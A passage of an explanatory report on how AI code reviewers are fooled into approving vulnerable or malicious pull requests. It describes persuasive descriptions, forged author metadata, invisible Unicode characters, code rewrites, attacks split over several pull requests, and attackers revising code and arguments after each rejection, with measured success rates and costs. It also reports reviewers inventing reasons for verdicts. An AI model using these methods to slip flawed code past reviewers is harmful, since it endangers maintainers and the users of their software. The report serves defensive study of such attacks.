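| Task: find violations or confirm compliance | 25 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Earlier scan: vulnerable or safe | 19 | −9 | 28 | 4 |

The wording of the stakes had the largest effect overall, and nearly all of that effect came from the reassuring version. (Shahriar and colleagues use "framing" only for the stakes and the task, a narrower sense than the one here.) A reminder that passing safe code avoids needless delays lowered detection by 25 points on average, compared with a neutral request. A warning about the damage from a missed flaw barely changed detection, perhaps because a request for a security review already implies that missed flaws are harmful.

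This should interest maintainers more than attackers, because maintainers write the reviewer's instructions. Those tired of pointless comments may tell the reviewer to avoid false alarms. The study suggests that such an instruction can considerably reduce detection, although it tested only one wording and the models judged isolated functions.

The author's reputation had little effect on the commercial models. GPT-5.2 found slightly more flaws in code credited to the security expert. Of the 28 vulnerable functions where its verdict changed, it caught 23 only under the expert's name and 5 only under the junior developer's, a split that chance would rarely produce. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the split was 15 to 12. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite biases that cancel out, but an unbiased model whose answers vary slightly between runs would produce the same pattern. Repeating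 the same prompt many times for those 27 functions would show which explanation is right.

An earlier verdict had a stronger effect on Claude. It flagged 73% of the vulnerable functions with the neutral request, 61% when told that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, and 89% when told that the analysis had marked it vulnerable. GPT-5.2, by contrast, flagged fewer functions when told that a scanner had found a problem. A clean scan is evidence that code is safe, but if a project passes static analysis results to its AI reviewer and the reviewer relies on them, the project no longer has two independent checks.

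#### More alarms without better judgement

Across 48 combinations of model and wording, detection of real flaws and false alarms rose together, with each extra percentage point of detection bringing almost exactly one extra point of false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob. A reviewer could sensibly look harder at code from a newcomer or code that a scanner has flagged, but if the models were doing this, they would find more real flaws without raising many more false alarms.

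In nearly every condition, about half of the functions the models flagged were vulnerable. Flagging at random would have done as well, since half of all the C and C++ functions were vulnerable. The models also tended to invent reasons for their verdicts. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict to "vulnerable" on nine flawed functions when shown the expert's name, but named the actual flaw in only two.

This agrees with the first experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues. In both studies, the models were close to guessing, which limits what either study can prove. The vulnerable and repaired versions differed very little, and Shahriar and colleagues showed the models a single function and allowed them ten words of explanation. A pull request is easier to review in one respect, because the diff shows which check was removed. Context may matter less when the evidence is that clear. Within the study, the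 author's reputation had a smaller effect for flaws with an obvious visual signature (9 points) than for those that require following the program's logic (17 points).

Shahriar and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could deliberately exploit these effects in a simulated review tool. They took only flaws that a model had caught without any metadata, then added forged metadata with several reassuring signals. The open models passed 75% to 97% of those flaws as safe, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for GPT-5.2 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers didn't measure how many verdicts would have changed with neutral metadata or on a second attempt. Such changes could account for a good part of the 16% rate, but would matter little for the 97% rate. The researchers also left out repaired code, so the test doesn't show whether the forged metadata suppressed false alarms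 just as strongly.

### A reviewer told to trust famous names

In spring 2026, the security company Manifold Security got a reviewer based on Claude to approve malicious code by putting a well-known developer's name on it. Git, which most projects use to record changes, stores the author of a commit as ordinary text, so whoever creates the commit can enter someone else's name and email address. The blog post *co authored by is a lie* dates the test to April and also reports that the automated workflow then merged the code.

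The result is weaker evidence about Claude than the headlines suggest. According to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, the workflow was set up to approve requests from "recognized industry legends" automatically. The reviewer followed that instruction and had no means of confirming who had written the code. In Shahriar and colleagues' study, the author's reputation had only a small effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is another reason to doubt that a famous name alone would have been enough. Testing this would require submitting the same code to a reviewer without that rule, and SC Media does not report that Manifold did so.

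The test is still a fair warning, because real projects may well have rules like this. Maintainers trust some contributors more than others, and it is natural to include that in the model's instructions. But the model should not decide who someone is from text that the submitter controls. GitHub records which account opened a pull request and can verify cryptographically signed commits, so ordinary software can check either one before the model reviews the code. Relying on signatures alone would exclude many honest people, since research cited by Shahriar and colleagues found that about 95% of users don't sign their commits. Neither check helps if an attacker has stolen a trusted person's account, so identity should not replace a review of the code.

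### Whether people are harder to persuade

People are also susceptible to framing, an effect psychologists described long before anyone looked for it in language models. In a classic experiment that Shahriar and colleagues recount, people who had just seen the random number 65 estimated on average that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while those who had seen the number 10 estimated 25%. An AI reviewer that is swayed by a persuasive description might therefore be no worse than the human reviewer it replaces.

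Research on code review gives this objection some support. Melo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Charoenwet and colleagues, who found that projects often acknowledge a reviewer's security concerns without fixing the problem. In one case, a reviewer worried that a change would leak sensitive data, and the developer overcame this concern by saying the design was deliberate. Much the same happened to the weaker models. Other work cited by Melo and colleagues found that reviewers of ChromeOS's open-source code were more likely to miss vulnerabilities when a change touched more files and directories. It also found that people read a patch differently when it is labeled as machine-written, and that decisions on pull requests depend partly on the relationship between the contributor and the person who merges.

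None of this measures how often a persuasive description gets a person to approve a vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues didn't test people, although they expect their machine-written descriptions would have made human reviewers suspicious. They also cite evidence that models are more sensitive to framing than people are, but it comes from research on moral decisions. The objection is therefore reasonable but untested. A direct comparison would give programmers and models the same pull requests with the same descriptions.

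The evidence from real incidents is anecdotal. In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent's arguments made the student doubt his correct warning until he tested the code. In November 2026, the chief executive of Todoist, a task-management app, said that the company's AI reviewer had treated a data thief's pull requests as completely normal. He added that a junior developer would have raised the alarm (Faisal, 2026, *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*). His claim about a junior developer is a guess made in hindsight, and the thief may not have tried to persuade the reviewer.

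Even if people and models were equally easy to persuade on average, an attacker could more easily reuse a description that persuades a model. Thousands of projects can use the same model with similar instructions, so a description that works on one of them has a good chance of working on many. Persuading one maintainer gives an attacker no such advantage with the next.

People and models also seem to miss different things. A long list of harmless edits can wear a person out, but a capable model will compare it with the diff line by line. A false claim of earlier approval was among the most effective descriptions against the weaker models, but it is the easiest for a maintainer to refute, because the maintainer supposedly gave that approval.

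## Harmful behaviour that is hard to see in the code

An attacker can hide the harm in the change itself, without giving the reviewer orders or lying in the description. "Obfuscation" refers to several ways of doing this, some of which expose the attacker far more than others. The code may be unreadable, it may contain characters that make it display differently from how it runs, or the harmful material may be in a file that nobody opens. The change may also contain an ordinary flaw, in full view, that looks like an honest mistake.

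### Unreadable code

Standard tools can rewrite a JavaScript program so that it still works but people can't follow it. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that only prints "Hello World!", which one such tool lengthens from 6 tokens to 790.

Unreadable code in a pull request is a warning in itself. Maintainers have to look after whatever they accept, so they can refuse code they can't read without deciding whether it is malicious. The warning is much weaker in published packages, because companies obfuscate legitimate products to deter copying and build tools routinely pack many source files into one. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a harmless package, with over 5,000 downloads a week, that a model flagged as malicious just because it contained encoded code.

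Readable code can also be malicious, since many attackers evidently don't obfuscate their code. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports obfuscation in only 40 of the 92 malicious packages that its detector found. The true share could be higher, because the detector may have missed heavily obfuscated packages.

Obfuscation also makes files larger, and can make them too large for the model to take in. In June 2026 attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads, and put their encoded program in a 4.5-megabyte file. Scanners often skip such files. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran two kinds of scanner on 512 package files of more than 25,000 tokens each, using three inexpensive models. Depending on the combination of scanner and model, between 69% and 86% of the files were analysed. When other software first decoded and trimmed the code, the scanners analysed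 at least 98.8% of the files, and the share of malicious files they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. All four researchers work for Socket, which sells package scanning, so they have an interest in the result, but anyone can confirm the basic problem by checking whether a file fits into a model's input.

### Characters that display differently from how they run

Unicode, the standard computers use to represent text, includes invisible characters that switch the direction of writing, because some languages run from right to left. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed that these characters can make source code display in one order and run in another, an attack they called Trojan Source. What looks like a security check may be part of a comment, so it never runs. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, their page about the attack, also describes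 a variant with look-alike letters, in which two functions seem to have the same name but the computer treats them as different.

The researchers kept the discovery secret for 99 days while the makers of compilers, editors and hosting sites added defences, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021). GitHub announced in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) that it would mark files containing characters that change the direction of text. In May 2025, it added a warning for hidden Unicode text in general, noting that AI in particular may interpret such text differently from how it appears (GitHub, 2025).

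Neither warning dealt with look-alike letters. That same month, *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025), published by the data-transfer project curl, described how contributor James Fuller had replaced one letter of a web address with a look-alike inside a larger clean-up. No human reviewer or automatic check caught it. GitHub's diff page marked such a line as changed, but the old and new versions looked identical. Gitea, a rival hosting program, highlighted the odd letter. GitHub told curl the same day that it was working on a fix.

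The curl team added an automatic check that rejects unusual characters everywhere except in a short list of approved places. This was fairly easy because curl's files consist almost entirely of plain English letters and symbols. A project with comments in Chinese or Greek would need a more careful rule.

Criminals now use invisible characters too. Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* describes GlassWorm, a campaign that had compromised hundreds of open-source components by March 2026. Its operators submitted what looked like small fixes but contained a malicious program encoded in invisible characters. The code that extracted and ran the program was still visible, so an attentive reviewer could have noticed it.

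This kind of concealment gives a person no warning, but ordinary software can detect it almost perfectly by looking for characters that rarely belong in source code. An AI reviewer is probably better at detecting it than a person but worse than such software. It receives the stored characters, not the picture on the screen, so a reordered display shouldn't fool it as it does a person. But the Cambridge researchers got the idea for Trojan Source from their earlier work, in which similar characters broke machine-learning systems for translation and content filtering. A fixed check that runs before the model takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model detecting the characters.

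### Files that nobody reads

Copilot skips lists of packages, log files and SVG images, according to GitHub's documentation. GitHub's *Copilot code review new configurations and controls* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators exclude other parts of a project. CodeRabbit skips generated code, binary files and files that record exact package versions, unless the project overrides these defaults.

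These exclusions save money and spare people pointless comments on machine-generated files. But the AI reviewer never sees the excluded files, so it can't notice signs that something is hidden in them. The presence of such a file isn't suspicious either, because honest pull requests routinely include them.

People tend to skip the same files that AI reviewers skip. The XZ backdoor was in test files that few people would examine, and Malwarebytes says that with GhostCommit, a human reviewer may read the code and ignore an attached image. If a person and an AI reviewer both skip a file, a change can get two approvals without either of them having looked at that file.

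CodeRabbit at least lists in each review summary the files that its default rules skipped, so the maintainer can open them. This feature is worth looking for when choosing a reviewer.

Attackers may already be moving harmful code to files that get less attention. *One Detector Fits All* cites an earlier study in which 68.6% of malicious Python packages had the harmful code in their installation script, which scanners check closely. In its own sample, the share was 38%, and 41% of the packages had the code in ordinary source files. The two studies looked at different packages, so the change could also come from differences between the samples.

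### Flaws that look like honest mistakes

The last kind of harmful change is a flaw left in plain view. Linux kernel developers found, when they re-reviewed the University of Minnesota's patches, that careful people submit flawed code in good faith. A planted flaw can be identical to one of these honest mistakes, so the reviewer can't rely on suspicious-looking code and has to recognise the flaw itself.

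AI reviewers miss some flaws even when nobody tries to deceive them. Thornton lists the programs that defeated the commercial models most often when the code had no comments:

- **Race condition (missed by three of five models).** The program checks that an action is allowed and then carries it out. Something can change between the two steps, so that the check no longer applies.
- **Timing leak (missed by four).** The program compares a secret with a user's guess and always gives the right answer, but the time it takes depends on how close the guess was. An attacker who measures the delays can work out the secret.
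- **Interacting access rules (missed by three).** Each rule in the Java program is correct on its own, but together they leave a way around the restrictions.
- **Misused encryption (missed by two).** The flaw is visible only to someone who knows how Java's encryption library behaves.

By contrast, the models found every Java program in which an attacker's input could run as a command. This flaw is easier to recognise because the code visibly pastes input into a command. In a race condition, each line may be correct, so the reviewer has to work out what could change between one line and the next when two things happen at once. To find a timing leak, the reviewer has to consider how long the code takes to run as well as what it computes. The program's tests are unlikely to reveal either flaw, because a timing leak doesn't change the answers and the timing that triggers a race condition may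 never occur in a test.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Thornton's 100 programs cover 91 types of flaw, so the result for timing leaks may rest on a single program. Static analysis detected all 100 flaws, so even timing leaks have some feature that a fixed rule can match. But a rule may also match many harmless places, and it takes reasoning about execution to tell which are dangerous. The low scores that Melo and colleagues found for programs that use memory after releasing it also fit the explanation, because this flaw is a mistake in the order of events.

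GitHub seems to share this view, since it recommends Copilot's slower, more expensive setting for complex logic and security-sensitive code, and makes that setting the default. Administrators who switch to the cheaper setting should expect detection to drop most for these hard-to-see flaws.

### Why rewriting code can change the verdict

Two programs can do the same thing and look quite different. Variable names don't affect what a program does, but a language model reads them too. During training, the model learns that certain names, library calls and layouts often accompany vulnerabilities. These associations are useful because they are often right, but if a verdict depends on them, someone can change it by changing how the code looks without changing what it does.

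*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models rely on such associations. The researchers gave five models extra training in finding vulnerabilities, using vulnerable functions and unrelated harmless ones for some versions. These versions scored well on similar tests but wrongly flagged many repaired versions of vulnerable functions. They had apparently learned what vulnerable code tends to be about, but not what makes it vulnerable. Their verdicts also got worse when the researchers altered the code without changing what it did.

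Training the models to write out their reasoning first made them steadier, but they then found fewer of the real flaws. They still misread the order in which code runs and invented behaviour for library functions. Huang and colleagues expected the models to do worse when the vulnerable and repaired versions were more alike, but the correlation was below 0.1, too weak to matter much in practice. The study covers specially trained models, so a general model with tools may rely less on how the code looks.

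*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), by Sun, Oprea and Wong, found that some models caught at least 70% of vulnerabilities in unaltered code, but more than 87% of those they caught could be hidden by at least one rewriting that left the code's behaviour unchanged. A single rewriting would hide fewer, so the figure applies to an attacker who can try several. For someone choosing a reviewer, a good score on ordinary vulnerable code is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle deliberately altered code.

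### Attacks spread over several pull requests

The XZ Utils attack was hard to catch partly because the harm came from several changes working together. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers can detect such attacks. In August 2026, the researchers published 208 attacks on ten real projects, including 60 on Pretix, a program for selling tickets. All but 13 of the attacks are in Python. They used Claude Code to write the attacks and split each into two to eight pieces, usually two or three.

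Each attack's exploit had to fail against the original program, work once all the pieces were in place, and fail again if any one piece was missing. A reviewer could therefore stop an attack by rejecting any one of its pieces. The program's own tests had to pass throughout, and two people checked that each pull request looked plausible.

Wang and colleagues tested Alibaba's open-source reviewer OpenCodeReview, Claude Code and Copilot, each with two models. They gave the reviewers each attack in four versions: as one pull request, split across several pull requests, split with 16 genuine pull requests in between, and split with each piece sharing a pull request with a genuine change. In the last version, the pull request's description gave a plausible reason for everything in the diff. They counted an attack as detected if a review named the planted weakness and linked it to a pull request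 that contained part of it.

| Model and reviewer | One pull request | Split | Split, 16 others in between | Pieces mixed with genuine changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Copilot | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
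| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

Splitting an attack never lowered detection, and sometimes raised it, by up to five percentage points. The extra reviews may have made up for each piece being harder to recognise than the whole, since a three-part attack gives the reviewer three chances to detect it. Claude Code with Haiku detected 67% of attacks when it saw them whole and 71% when they were split. If the three reviews were independent, each would need to succeed only about 34% of the time to reach 71%. A project gets the benefit of extra reviews only if it reviews every pull request, and by default Copilot reviews one only when somebody asks.

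Mixing the pieces with genuine changes lowered detection by 10 to 18 points compared with splitting alone. Wang and colleagues made the diff longer and also gave it a description that offered an innocent explanation, so the description may have lowered detection as much as the extra code did. Testing the same mixed diffs with neutral descriptions would show how much each contributed.

The 16 genuine pull requests in between lowered detection by 5 to 13 points, even though the reviewer still examined one pull request at a time. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since each reviewer saw each version only once and five points is only about ten attacks. But detection fell in all six combinations.

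Even when a single pull request contained the complete attack, the reviewers missed between 21% and 58% of attacks. For most combinations of model and product, this miss rate was larger than the increase caused by any of the disguises. Both the model and the software around it made a large difference. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the three products detected between 56% and 67% of the undivided attacks. None of the models tested was its maker's most powerful, and newer ones may do better. The Copilot results may also differ from what customers get, because GitHub may use other models for customers.

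### How much to review at once

An obvious defence against an attack split into several pieces is to show the reviewer all the recent changes together. Wang and colleagues tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5 in each product, and added as many as 24 genuine pull requests to the same input. The table compares the results with those from separate reviews.

| Reviewer | Separate reviews, none added | Separate reviews, 24 added | One review of everything, none added | One review of everything, 24 added |
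|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 60% | 50% | 56% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 60% | 67% | 22% |
| Copilot | 62% | 54% | 61% | 22% |

When the input contained only the attack, a single review of the whole attack did almost as well as separate reviews of its pieces. With 24 genuine pull requests added to the input, the single review caught only 16% to 22% of the attacks, while separate reviews still caught 50% to 60%. The single review's detection rate fell by 39 to 45 points, or more than 80 of the 208 attacks, which is far too many to be chance.

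Wang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The model may miss important lines in a long input. It may also report only a limited number of problems per review, however much code it reads. Reviewing 27 pull requests separately also uses more computing than a single review, which may explain part of the advantage. A fairer comparison would give the single review as much computing as all the separate reviews combined.

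The reviewer still needs access to earlier changes. In the version with 16 genuine pull requests in between, detection fell by another 4 to 11 points when Wang and colleagues blocked the reviewers from seeing the project's history. So it seems best to review each pull request separately and let the reviewer look up older changes when it has a reason to. Maintainers can also ask contributors to split a pull request that mixes unrelated changes. This takes honest contributors some time, but many projects already ask for it because smaller changes are also easier for people to review.

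When a package is shortened for a model to review, the way the code is selected affects accuracy. *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) compared ways of shortening packages for a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The model classified 87% of packages correctly when software picked out the code that handled potentially dangerous data, compared with 75% when the software cut each package into chunks. But those results cover only the 2,537 packages, out of more than 7,000, that the software could trace. The software often found nothing to select in obfuscated packages, so they would need decoding first.

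### Whether a reviewer must prove intent

One of the PRWeaver attacks changed how a website remembers a trusted browser. Two small edits together let a thief keep using a stolen cookie, the file that identifies the browser, after the owner reset the password. The AI reviewer described both edits correctly, but called them deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and reported no security problem.

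The edits were indeed deliberate, but every backdoor is deliberate too. The maintainer needed to know what a thief could do after the change, and the reviewer could have explained that without speculating about the author's motives.

If a reviewer needed proof of intent to reject a change, it would let through every planted flaw that looks like an honest mistake, because the diff is the same in both cases. If harm is enough reason to reject a change, the reviewer stops both planted flaws and honest mistakes. An honest contributor then has to fix the code, which they would presumably want to do anyway.

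However, projects sometimes weaken a safeguard for good reasons, for instance because it keeps locking out legitimate users. A reviewer that blocked every such change would annoy maintainers until they ignored it or turned it off. PRWeaver doesn't show how serious this problem is, because its detection rates don't count warnings about harmless changes. The AI reviewer could instead withhold its approval, state the consequence of the change, and let a maintainer decide whether the trade-off is acceptable. The maintainer may well approve the change, but then someone with authority over the project has made the decision.

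How much proof of harm to require is harder to decide. Gong and colleagues require a working exploit, which is a good standard for research but a bad one for deciding what to merge. In PRWeaver, no exploit works until the last piece is in place, so a reviewer that had to demonstrate an attack would approve every piece except the last. It might also approve unreadable code because it couldn't work out what the code did. To block a merge, it should be enough that a change removes a protection without a reason the maintainers can check, or that nobody can tell what the change does.

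Intent becomes important after a rejection, when maintainers have to decide whether to trust the contributor's other work. A missing check is weak evidence of intent, but invisible characters that reorder a security check are much stronger evidence because people rarely add them by accident.

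## Attackers who learn from rejections

After a rejection, a contributor can change the submission and try again. Honest contributors do this all the time, and review would be of little use if they couldn't. An attacker can do it too, and may well get a different answer. Melo and colleagues quote two GLM-5 reviews of the same diff, submitted with different descriptions. One contains a warning that the diff removed critical security checks, and the other contains praise for correctly applying earlier feedback. An attacker would read the first verdict before writing the second description, but nobody did so in their benchmark.

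### Why retrying favours the attacker

The argument that retrying gives attackers a decisive advantage has three premises:

1. The attacker can try again after a rejection, perhaps on a private copy of the reviewer.
2. The project sees only the version that the attacker finally submits.
3. One approval is enough.

If all three are true, the reviewer has to reject every version, while the attacker needs only one approval. Alexopoulos and colleagues call this a fundamental asymmetry.

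The first premise is true of most open-source projects. Their agents' instructions are public, so anyone can run the same review themselves, and a hosted service sells the same reviewer to everybody. The copy may still differ from the original, because the project may have private settings or the vendor may change the model. In discussing its own prompt injection tests, Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Neither point is very reassuring for a project whose review set-up is public, because the attacker knows the system and can make the repeated attempts on a copy.

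The second premise depends on where the attacker practises. Rejections on a private copy leave no trace in the project, but those on the project's own site stay on the pull request's page, where a maintainer or an AI reviewer can read them.

The third premise holds only when the AI reviewer's approval is the last requirement for a merge. If a person must also approve the change, the attacker has passed only one of two reviews.

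Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of approval and no attempt affects another. The chance that the reviewer rejects all of *n* attempts is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one approval is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. Over 11 attempts, that is about 10% if *p* is 1%, 43% if *p* is 5%, and 91% if *p* is 20%. A single test can therefore make a reviewer look more reliable than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

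### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula treats every flaw as equally hard to get approved. Suppose instead that a reviewer always approves five of 100 flaws and always rejects the other 95. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but after 11 attempts at each flaw, the attacker has gotten only five approved, or 5%, while the formula gives 43%. Real reviewers fall between these extremes. The more the flaws differ in difficulty, the more the formula overstates how often plain repetition succeeds.

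Alexopoulos and colleagues tested whether resubmitting a rejected change gets it approved. They took rejected pull requests that undid a security fix and contained no persuasive text, and ran the same review ten more times on each. Claude Code approved the change in 7 of 160 repeat reviews (4%), and CodeRabbit in 11 of 130 (8%). If those approvals had fallen at random, about 6 of the 16 Claude Code cases and 8 of the 13 CodeRabbit cases would have received at least one. Only two did in each group. So resubmitting the same change mostly fails, and the few approvals are concentrated on a few flaws.

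Tests of prompt injection show the same clustering over many more attempts. In a test that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, without the company's extra detectors, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. By the formula, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in practically all 40 scenarios, but it never succeeded in 13 of them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against an older model. For ten attempts, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success, close to the measured 33.6%, but for a hundred it predicts 99%, far above the measured 63%.

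Clustering protects a particular piece of code better than it protects a whole project, because an attacker who doesn't care which flaw gets in can abandon the ones that keep getting rejected and try others.

The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing between attempts. If each rejection includes the reason, the chance of approval can rise from one attempt to the next, and the formula understates the danger. Determining which error is larger requires an experiment.

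### Tests on deployed reviewers

Alexopoulos and colleagues ran that experiment on 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 real projects, 17 of them with Claude Code as the reviewer and 16 with CodeRabbit. These figures come from the paper's current version, from October 2026. The first version, from March, reported different ones. Spinellis (2026), a co-author, says the paper will appear in 2027 at ICSE, a major software engineering conference.

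The researchers submitted each reversed fix without persuasion, then with fixed persuasive templates, and then with text tailored to the change. For the tailored text, an AI agent rewrote the description to answer the reviewer's objections. The reviewer saw at most eleven versions, the first draft and ten revisions, all with the same code.

Without any persuasion, 4 of the 33 changes passed, one with Claude Code and three with CodeRabbit. The templates brought no lasting gain and sometimes backfired, because such open attempts at influence made the reviewer suspicious. The tailored text got 32 of the 33 changes approved, 15 on the first draft and 17 after at least one revision. Since four would have passed anyway, persuasion accounts for the approval of 28 of the 29 changes that the reviewers had rejected in plain form.

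To distinguish the effect of learning from feedback from that of chance, the researchers had the agent write ten new first drafts for each of the 17 changes that needed revision, without showing it any feedback. The table also includes the repeated plain submissions for comparison.

| What the attacker did | Approved at least once, Claude Code | Approved at least once, CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted the same plain pull request ten more times | 2 of 16 | 2 of 13 |
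| Submitted ten new persuasive drafts, without feedback | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Revised one description up to ten times, using feedback | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

The success rate in the last row is 100% because the researchers chose only cases in which revision had worked. This selection makes little difference, since revision failed in only one case overall. Ten new drafts got fewer than half of these changes approved, so much of the success came from feedback and the rest from extra attempts.

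The tailored versions were also approved more consistently. When the researchers repeated the reviews of the successful ones, Claude Code approved them again in 76% of the reruns and CodeRabbit in 66%. The best draft written without feedback passed three of its five reruns. Even after an attacker obtains an approval on a private copy, the project's own reviewer may still reject the same text, with a chance of roughly one in four for Claude Code and one in three for CodeRabbit. The 97% success rate counts approvals on the private copy, and the chance of passing a single real review afterwards is lower.

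Some reviews printed in the first version suggest that the reviewer graded the submitter's argument instead of examining the code. One change removed a check in Strapi, which reopened a way around its access controls. The description offered a supposed proof that nobody could exploit this, and the reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security. Without the description, it called the missing check a critical concern. In other cases, the reviewer approved the change and praised the submitter for a thorough security analysis. After a rejection, an attacker can always revise the argument to answer the last objection.

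In that first version, Claude Code still rejected the malicious change in one project after three revisions. The message on the original fix began with a warning in capitals that it was a critical security fix, and the researchers think this probably alerted the reviewer. Clearly labelling security fixes takes maintainers no extra effort, but it also helps anyone searching the history for flaws to reintroduce.

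The experiment leaves some doubt about how dangerous the approved changes were. A security researcher checked that each one undid the logic of the old fix, but nobody ran an exploit. If a project had since added another safeguard, approving the change may have been harmless.

### When the attacker revises the code

An attacker can remove a defect that the reviewer has found by changing the code, but not by rewriting the description. The new code may still be dangerous in a way that the reviewer didn't mention. Gong and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with an attacker that repairs what the reviewer complained about while keeping the program exploitable. They used 159 vulnerabilities, allowed the attacker at most five reviews for each, and counted a success only if an exploit still worked on the approved code.

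They compared this with earlier methods, including Alexopoulos and colleagues' persuasive descriptions and Wu and Nita-Rotaru's adaptive comments. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one, given the number of cases.

| What the attacker could change | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
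|---|---|---|
| Code | 20.8% (15.2–27.7) | 15.7% (10.9–22.2) |
| Title and description, revised after each rejection | 8.2% (4.8–13.5) | 1.3% (0.3–4.5) |
| Title and description, in five fixed styles | 4.4% (2.1–8.8) | 1.3% (0.3–4.5) |
| Code comments, revised after each rejection | 1.3% (0.3–4.5) | 1.3% (0.3–4.5) |
| Code and description | 25.8% (19.6–33.1) | Not reported |
| Code and replies to the reviewer | 22.6% (16.8–29.7) | Not reported |
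| Code, description and replies | 44.0% (36.5–51.8) | Not reported |

Against both reviewers, revising the code succeeded more often than every method that left it unchanged, by margins too large to be chance. The size of the advantage is less certain. Gong and colleagues say that revising the code succeeded 12.5 times as often as the best alternative against GPT-5.5, but that ratio compares 25 successes with two, and one or two more successes for the alternative would have cut it by a third or a half. The intervals for the two reviewers also overlap, so the results don't establish that GPT-5.5 is harder to fool this way than Sonnet 5.

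Of the 33 vulnerabilities that code revision got past Sonnet 5, 27 did not get through with any of the other three methods. Making the reviewer immune to persuasion would not have stopped any of those 27.

#### How a correct review leads to a wrong approval

One case involved a package that sends files to web browsers. The reviewer noticed that a faulty check let visitors reach files outside the intended folder, and asked for a proper check. After the attacker added one, the reviewer ran the program, confirmed that the forbidden requests no longer worked, and approved the change. But the new check tested only the text of the requested address. A link inside the permitted folder could still lead to a file outside it, and the exploit retrieved such a file.

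In another case, the reviewer objected to a text-matching rule because certain inputs made it so slow that a visitor could tie up the program. The attacker replaced the rule with ordinary code that was also far too slow. The reviewer checked that the rule was gone but didn't measure how long the new code took.

Both reviewers made accurate criticisms and verified that the author had addressed them. Their mistake was to assume that their criticisms covered every danger in the change. Human reviewers could easily make the same mistake, since it is natural to review a second version by checking it against one's earlier comments.

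This kind of attack is also hard to recognise from the contributor's behaviour, because an attacker who makes each requested repair looks like a good contributor. Repeatedly rewriting the description while leaving the diff unchanged looks odd, and software could detect that pattern.

#### How many attempts it took

Ten of the 33 successes against Sonnet 5 (6.3% of the 159 vulnerabilities) came on the first submission, before the attacker had any feedback to learn from. Persuasive descriptions had led to only 13 approvals after up to five reviews, three more than a single neutral submission. Most of those 13 approvals may be for flaws that Sonnet 5 would have missed anyway.

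By the third review, the attacker had achieved 26 of its 33 successes. When it could also change the description and reply to comments, it had achieved 62 of its eventual 70 by then. A limit on resubmissions would therefore have to be very strict to prevent many of these approvals, which would hurt honest contributors, who often need several rounds of review.

#### Code and explanation together

The 44.0% result is surprising given the two above it in the table. Letting the attacker edit the description as well as the code added 8 successes, and letting it reply to comments added 3, but neither gain was statistically significant. Allowing both added 37. Gong and colleagues attribute this to coordination, in which the code repairs the visible part of the problem, the description presents the repair as complete, and the replies address any remaining doubts. In one case, the attacker protected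 one of two routes to a flaw and claimed that existing code protected the other. The reviewer accepted the claim without tracing it. In the code-only test, where the attacker couldn't make that claim, the reviewer had found the unprotected route.

That explanation fits the case, but a single run can't confirm it for the whole set. When the attacker could reply to comments, it got 19 new vulnerabilities through but lost 16 that had passed with code alone. An extra option shouldn't make an attacker fail, so many of those 16 losses probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. A vulnerability stopped in one run might well pass in another. The jump to 44.0% is too large to attribute to this variation, because the attacker gained 50 cases and lost 13.

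Products that ignore replies, as Copilot does, close one of these channels. The experiment suggests this could help a good deal against an attacker who uses all three when Sonnet 5 is the reviewer. Gong and colleagues don't report the same comparison for GPT-5.5.

#### What the attacker had to know

The attacker in these tests had a working exploit for each vulnerability and could check every new version before submitting it. If a version accidentally fixed the flaw, the attacker could try again without using up one of its five reviews. The attacking model sometimes refused, and those refusals didn't count either. The researchers had applied to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for verified security work and told the model what the study was for, but GPT-5.5 still usually refused to play the attacker, so they used Sonnet 5 throughout. A criminal would have to get past such refusals without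 a research purpose to cite, or use a model that doesn't refuse.

Money would be less of an obstacle. The complete code-revision test against Sonnet 5 cost $421, which is under $3 per vulnerability.

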